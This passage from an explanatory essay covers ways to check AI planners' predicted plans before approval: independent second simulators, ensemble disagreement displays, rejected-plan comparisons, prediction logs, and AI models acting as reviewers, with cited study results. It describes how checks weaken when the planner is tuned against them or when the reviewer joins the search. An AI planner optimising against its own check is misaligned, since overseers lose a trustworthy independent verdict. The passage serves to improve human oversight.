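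A second simulator gives less protection if designers also use it to find better plans. For example, they might run ten separate searches of 100 candidates and keep the winner that the second simulator scores highest, or run one search that ranks its 100 candidates by the average of both models' scores.

| Use of the second simulator | Its prediction for the final plan | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
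| Scores the winner of one search | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Picks among ten winners | 3.71 | 2.50 |
| Helps rank all 100 candidates | 3.07 | 2.05 |

The feedback produces better plans, but the second simulator now overestimates them by more than one unit. A reviewer who treats its score as an independent check will be too confident. Designers who want both better plans and an independent check need a third simulator that they keep out of the search.

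The second simulator can gradually become less useful as a check. If engineers adjust the planner each time a plan fails in that simulator, they remove the faults the simulator can detect and leave the ones it can't. A few adjustments a month may do little damage, but an automatic loop that adjusts the planner after every failure could make the check useless overnight.

A second simulator helps less if it shares the planner's errors. The round-trip check has the same weakness. If half of each model's error variance comes from a map that both use, the second simulator predicts 2.66 for the winning plan from a single search, so using it removes only half of the overestimate. On Mars, a simulator whose terrain came from the orbital images could have left out the ripples that Claude missed.

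Running a plan again in the planner's own simulator can still be useful. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for scientists planning a rover's day near the Moon's pole. In the simulated mission, the rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach an exit point. Drilling takes 5.5 hours at each site, which leaves about 7.5 hours for everything else. The rover's speed is uncertain, partly because a low sun interferes with its cameras in some directions.

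The rover's planner estimates a driving time that the rover should beat in 90% of runs, and fills the remaining time with survey detours. If the detours used all of it, roughly one run in ten would finish late, although a preview at typical speeds would show the rover arriving on time. To show how sensitive the plan is to delays, the assistant can roll it out many times at random speeds, or at the worst ones, and report how often it succeeds. But if the simulator's map lacks a crater, every run will lack it too.

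### Showing where several models disagree

Designers often train several world models and make the planner avoid plans on which the models disagree. Designers could show the disagreement to the reviewer instead.

Suppose five models predict the delivery robot's journey through the schoolyard. Four predict that it will arrive after 6 minutes, and the fifth predicts that it will find the far gate locked and arrive after 17. The average is 8.2 minutes, which none of the models predicts. A map with the five routes drawn separately would show one turning back at the gate. The reviewer could then ring the school to find out whether the gate is locked, which a penalty inside the planner can't establish.

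A display of this kind also shows the reviewer where to look. In the previous section's studies, people missed faults in material that looked reasonable throughout. A fork in the predicted path gives the reviewer one place to check and one question to answer. Drivers in Helldin and colleagues' study took control sooner when they could see the car's uncertainty. This is mildly encouraging, but those displays showed only the degree of uncertainty, not what else might happen.

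Agreement among the models is harder to interpret because their mistakes may not be independent. If each of the five models has a 40% chance of missing the locked gate and their mistakes are independent, all five miss it only about 1% of the time. But if they all learned from recordings made on a day when the gate was open, they may all miss it, and their agreement would make the wrong prediction look more convincing than it would from one model.

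Designers also have to choose between using the models' disagreement to guide the search and showing it to the reviewer. A planner that avoids disagreement will tend to submit plans on which the models agree, including some where they agree by chance or share an error. The reviewer would then see few forks, but that would be weaker evidence that the predictions are right. As with re-simulation, designers could keep one or two models out of the search and use them only for the display.

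### Showing the plans that lost

Perseverance's drivers already use a display of rejected options to understand why the rover's self-driving software chose one path over the others. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* presents an animation of the second drive in which black lines in front of the rover mark the paths the software was evaluating from moment to moment. The animation relies on data from the completed drive, so it helps the drivers judge the software afterwards. A similar display shown before a drive could help them decide whether to approve it.

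The alternatives have to differ enough from the chosen plan to be informative, and the runner-up in a cross-entropy search is usually too similar. A designer could get a better comparison by running the planner again with the chosen street forbidden. For the delivery robot, the reviewer would then see the main-road route next to the schoolyard route, and would see that avoiding the schoolyard adds five minutes. People may find it easier to reject a plan when they know what they will get instead.

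A very large lead over other plans can also be a warning. In the canal example, the best of 1,000 ordinary routes has a predicted value of about 4.6, while a route across the canal has 10. The gap gives a reviewer reason to investigate why that route scores so much better, but not to reject it, because sometimes the planner will have found a real shortcut. The comparison can't reveal an error that affects all the routes equally.

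Ho and colleagues' assistant lets scientists choose other drill sites or force a different order of visits. It then reruns the planner and explains how the new plan differs, using the mission's own vocabulary. In tests on prepared questions, 90.9% of its answers were faithful to the planner's output. This figure measures how accurately the assistant reports what the planner produced, not whether the planner is right about the Moon or whether scientists choose better plans with the assistant's help.

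### Keeping a record of predictions and outcomes

NASA's map of the planned and actual routes compares one plan with its result. With a log of many such comparisons, reviewers could discount a new preview according to how accurate the planner's past previews were. This resembles shrinkage, but the correction is based on actual results instead of assumptions about the size of the errors.

Suppose the delivery robot has completed 100 journeys and arrived an average of 2 minutes later than predicted. On 80 of them, the chosen route was predicted to be less than 2 minutes faster than the next-fastest route, and the average delay was 1 minute. On the other 20, the predicted lead was at least 2 minutes, and the average delay was 6 minutes. The planner now proposes a route with a predicted time of 6 minutes, 3 minutes faster than any other. Adding the overall average delay gives an estimate of 8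 minutes, but the 20 journeys with larger predicted leads are more relevant, and adding their average delay gives an estimate of 12 minutes.

The log should include the predicted states as well as the final result. If the robot reached the crossing at minute 7 as predicted, but reached the door at minute 15 instead of minute 11, the world model's prediction went wrong somewhere after the crossing. An engineer can look there first, and a reviewer can pay more attention to that part of the next preview.

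A log of executed plans contains only those that the planner chose and the reviewer approved, so it doesn't show how the runner-up would have done or whether a rejected plan would have been harmless. It goes out of date when designers change the world model. It also provides little evidence about rare disasters. After 100 journeys without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 3% per journey at the 95% confidence level.

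### AI models as reviewers

AI models that check predicted futures before acting have had mixed results in tests. Reviewers may still want to give the review to another AI model, because people can't run a second simulator in their heads or compare hundreds of logged journeys.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that handle images and text try an action in a simulator before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving through a house and handling objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so every prediction was correct. The table shows averages over four tasks for five of the models. "Used it" is the share of attempts in which the model used the simulator at least once.

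| Model | Used it | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, one did equally well and two improved slightly. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task. The models often planned again and again without making progress. Models that consulted the simulator more often also tended to fail more, but harder problems may have caused both.

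The one clear improvement was in GPT-5's success on the frozen lake, which rose from 77% to 89%. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at using previews. But most of these models did not make better decisions even with faithful previews of accurate rollouts. This result separates the problem of getting accurate predictions from the problem of using them, which are usually hard to tell apart.

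In a separate set of tests with questions about pictures, Qian and colleagues noticed that a model would form one guess and use a video generator to confirm it. If the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a plausible picture of the wrong answer, which made the model more certain. They recommend simulating several possibilities and seeing which best fits the evidence. This is a reason to show rejected plans to machine reviewers too.

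Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation*, describe a system that is more careful with its predictions. It guides an agent through city streets as follows:

1. A navigation network proposes a short movement.
2. A reviewing model judges the movement from the current camera view and a memory of what has happened so far.
3. If it can't decide and a preview might help, it requests a short predicted video.
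4. If the video is incoherent or inconclusive, the reviewing model relies on what the agent has actually observed.
5. It accepts the movement or proposes a different one, which goes through the same review, up to a fixed limit.
6. After the agent moves, the reviewing model compares the next real view with what it expected and updates the memory.

The last step works like a small prediction log, except that it tracks the agent's progress instead of building up a score for how reliable the videos are.

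On 4,634 routes in unfamiliar places, the navigation network alone succeeded 77.8% of the time. Review with memory but no videos raised this to 82.4%, and adding the videos raised it to 83.4%. Those percentages imply that the videos turned about 55 failures into successes and about 8 successes into failures. The videos helped more on routes longer than 20 metres, adding 3.7 percentage points. Without memory, they added 3.2 points over all routes, so some of the information they provide overlaps with what the agent can get from memory.

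Xie and colleagues ran these tests on recorded images. An agent that strayed more than a metre from the recorded positions failed automatically, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would have walked into something. To reach its best results, the full system also needed about 30 seconds of graphics-processor time per decision, mostly for the videos.

If the reviewing model supports none of the movements, the agent carries out the original proposal, even if the reviewing model has judged it wrong. An approval gate would block the proposal by default. Proceeding is reasonable on a pavement, where the agent can usually correct a bad step with the next one, but the agent should stop at the edge of a canal, where it may not be able to.

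Machine reviewers have some of the same weaknesses as human reviewers. They misread accurate predictions, and seeing a plausible picture of a wrong guess can make them more confident in it. They may also share more of the planner's blind spots than a person would. In Xie and colleagues' system, the same model judges the movements and proposes the replacements, so it may approve its own mistakes.

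A machine reviewer that can send plans back also becomes part of the search. The planner and the reviewer have then jointly selected the final movement for looking good, so a person at an approval gate shouldn't count the machine's verdict as a second opinion. When Xie and colleagues allowed more computation per decision, they saw no sign of damage from this, as success levelled off but didn't fall. But their system reviews a handful of movements at a time, while a planner using the cross-entropy method could submit thousands of candidates to the same reviewer.
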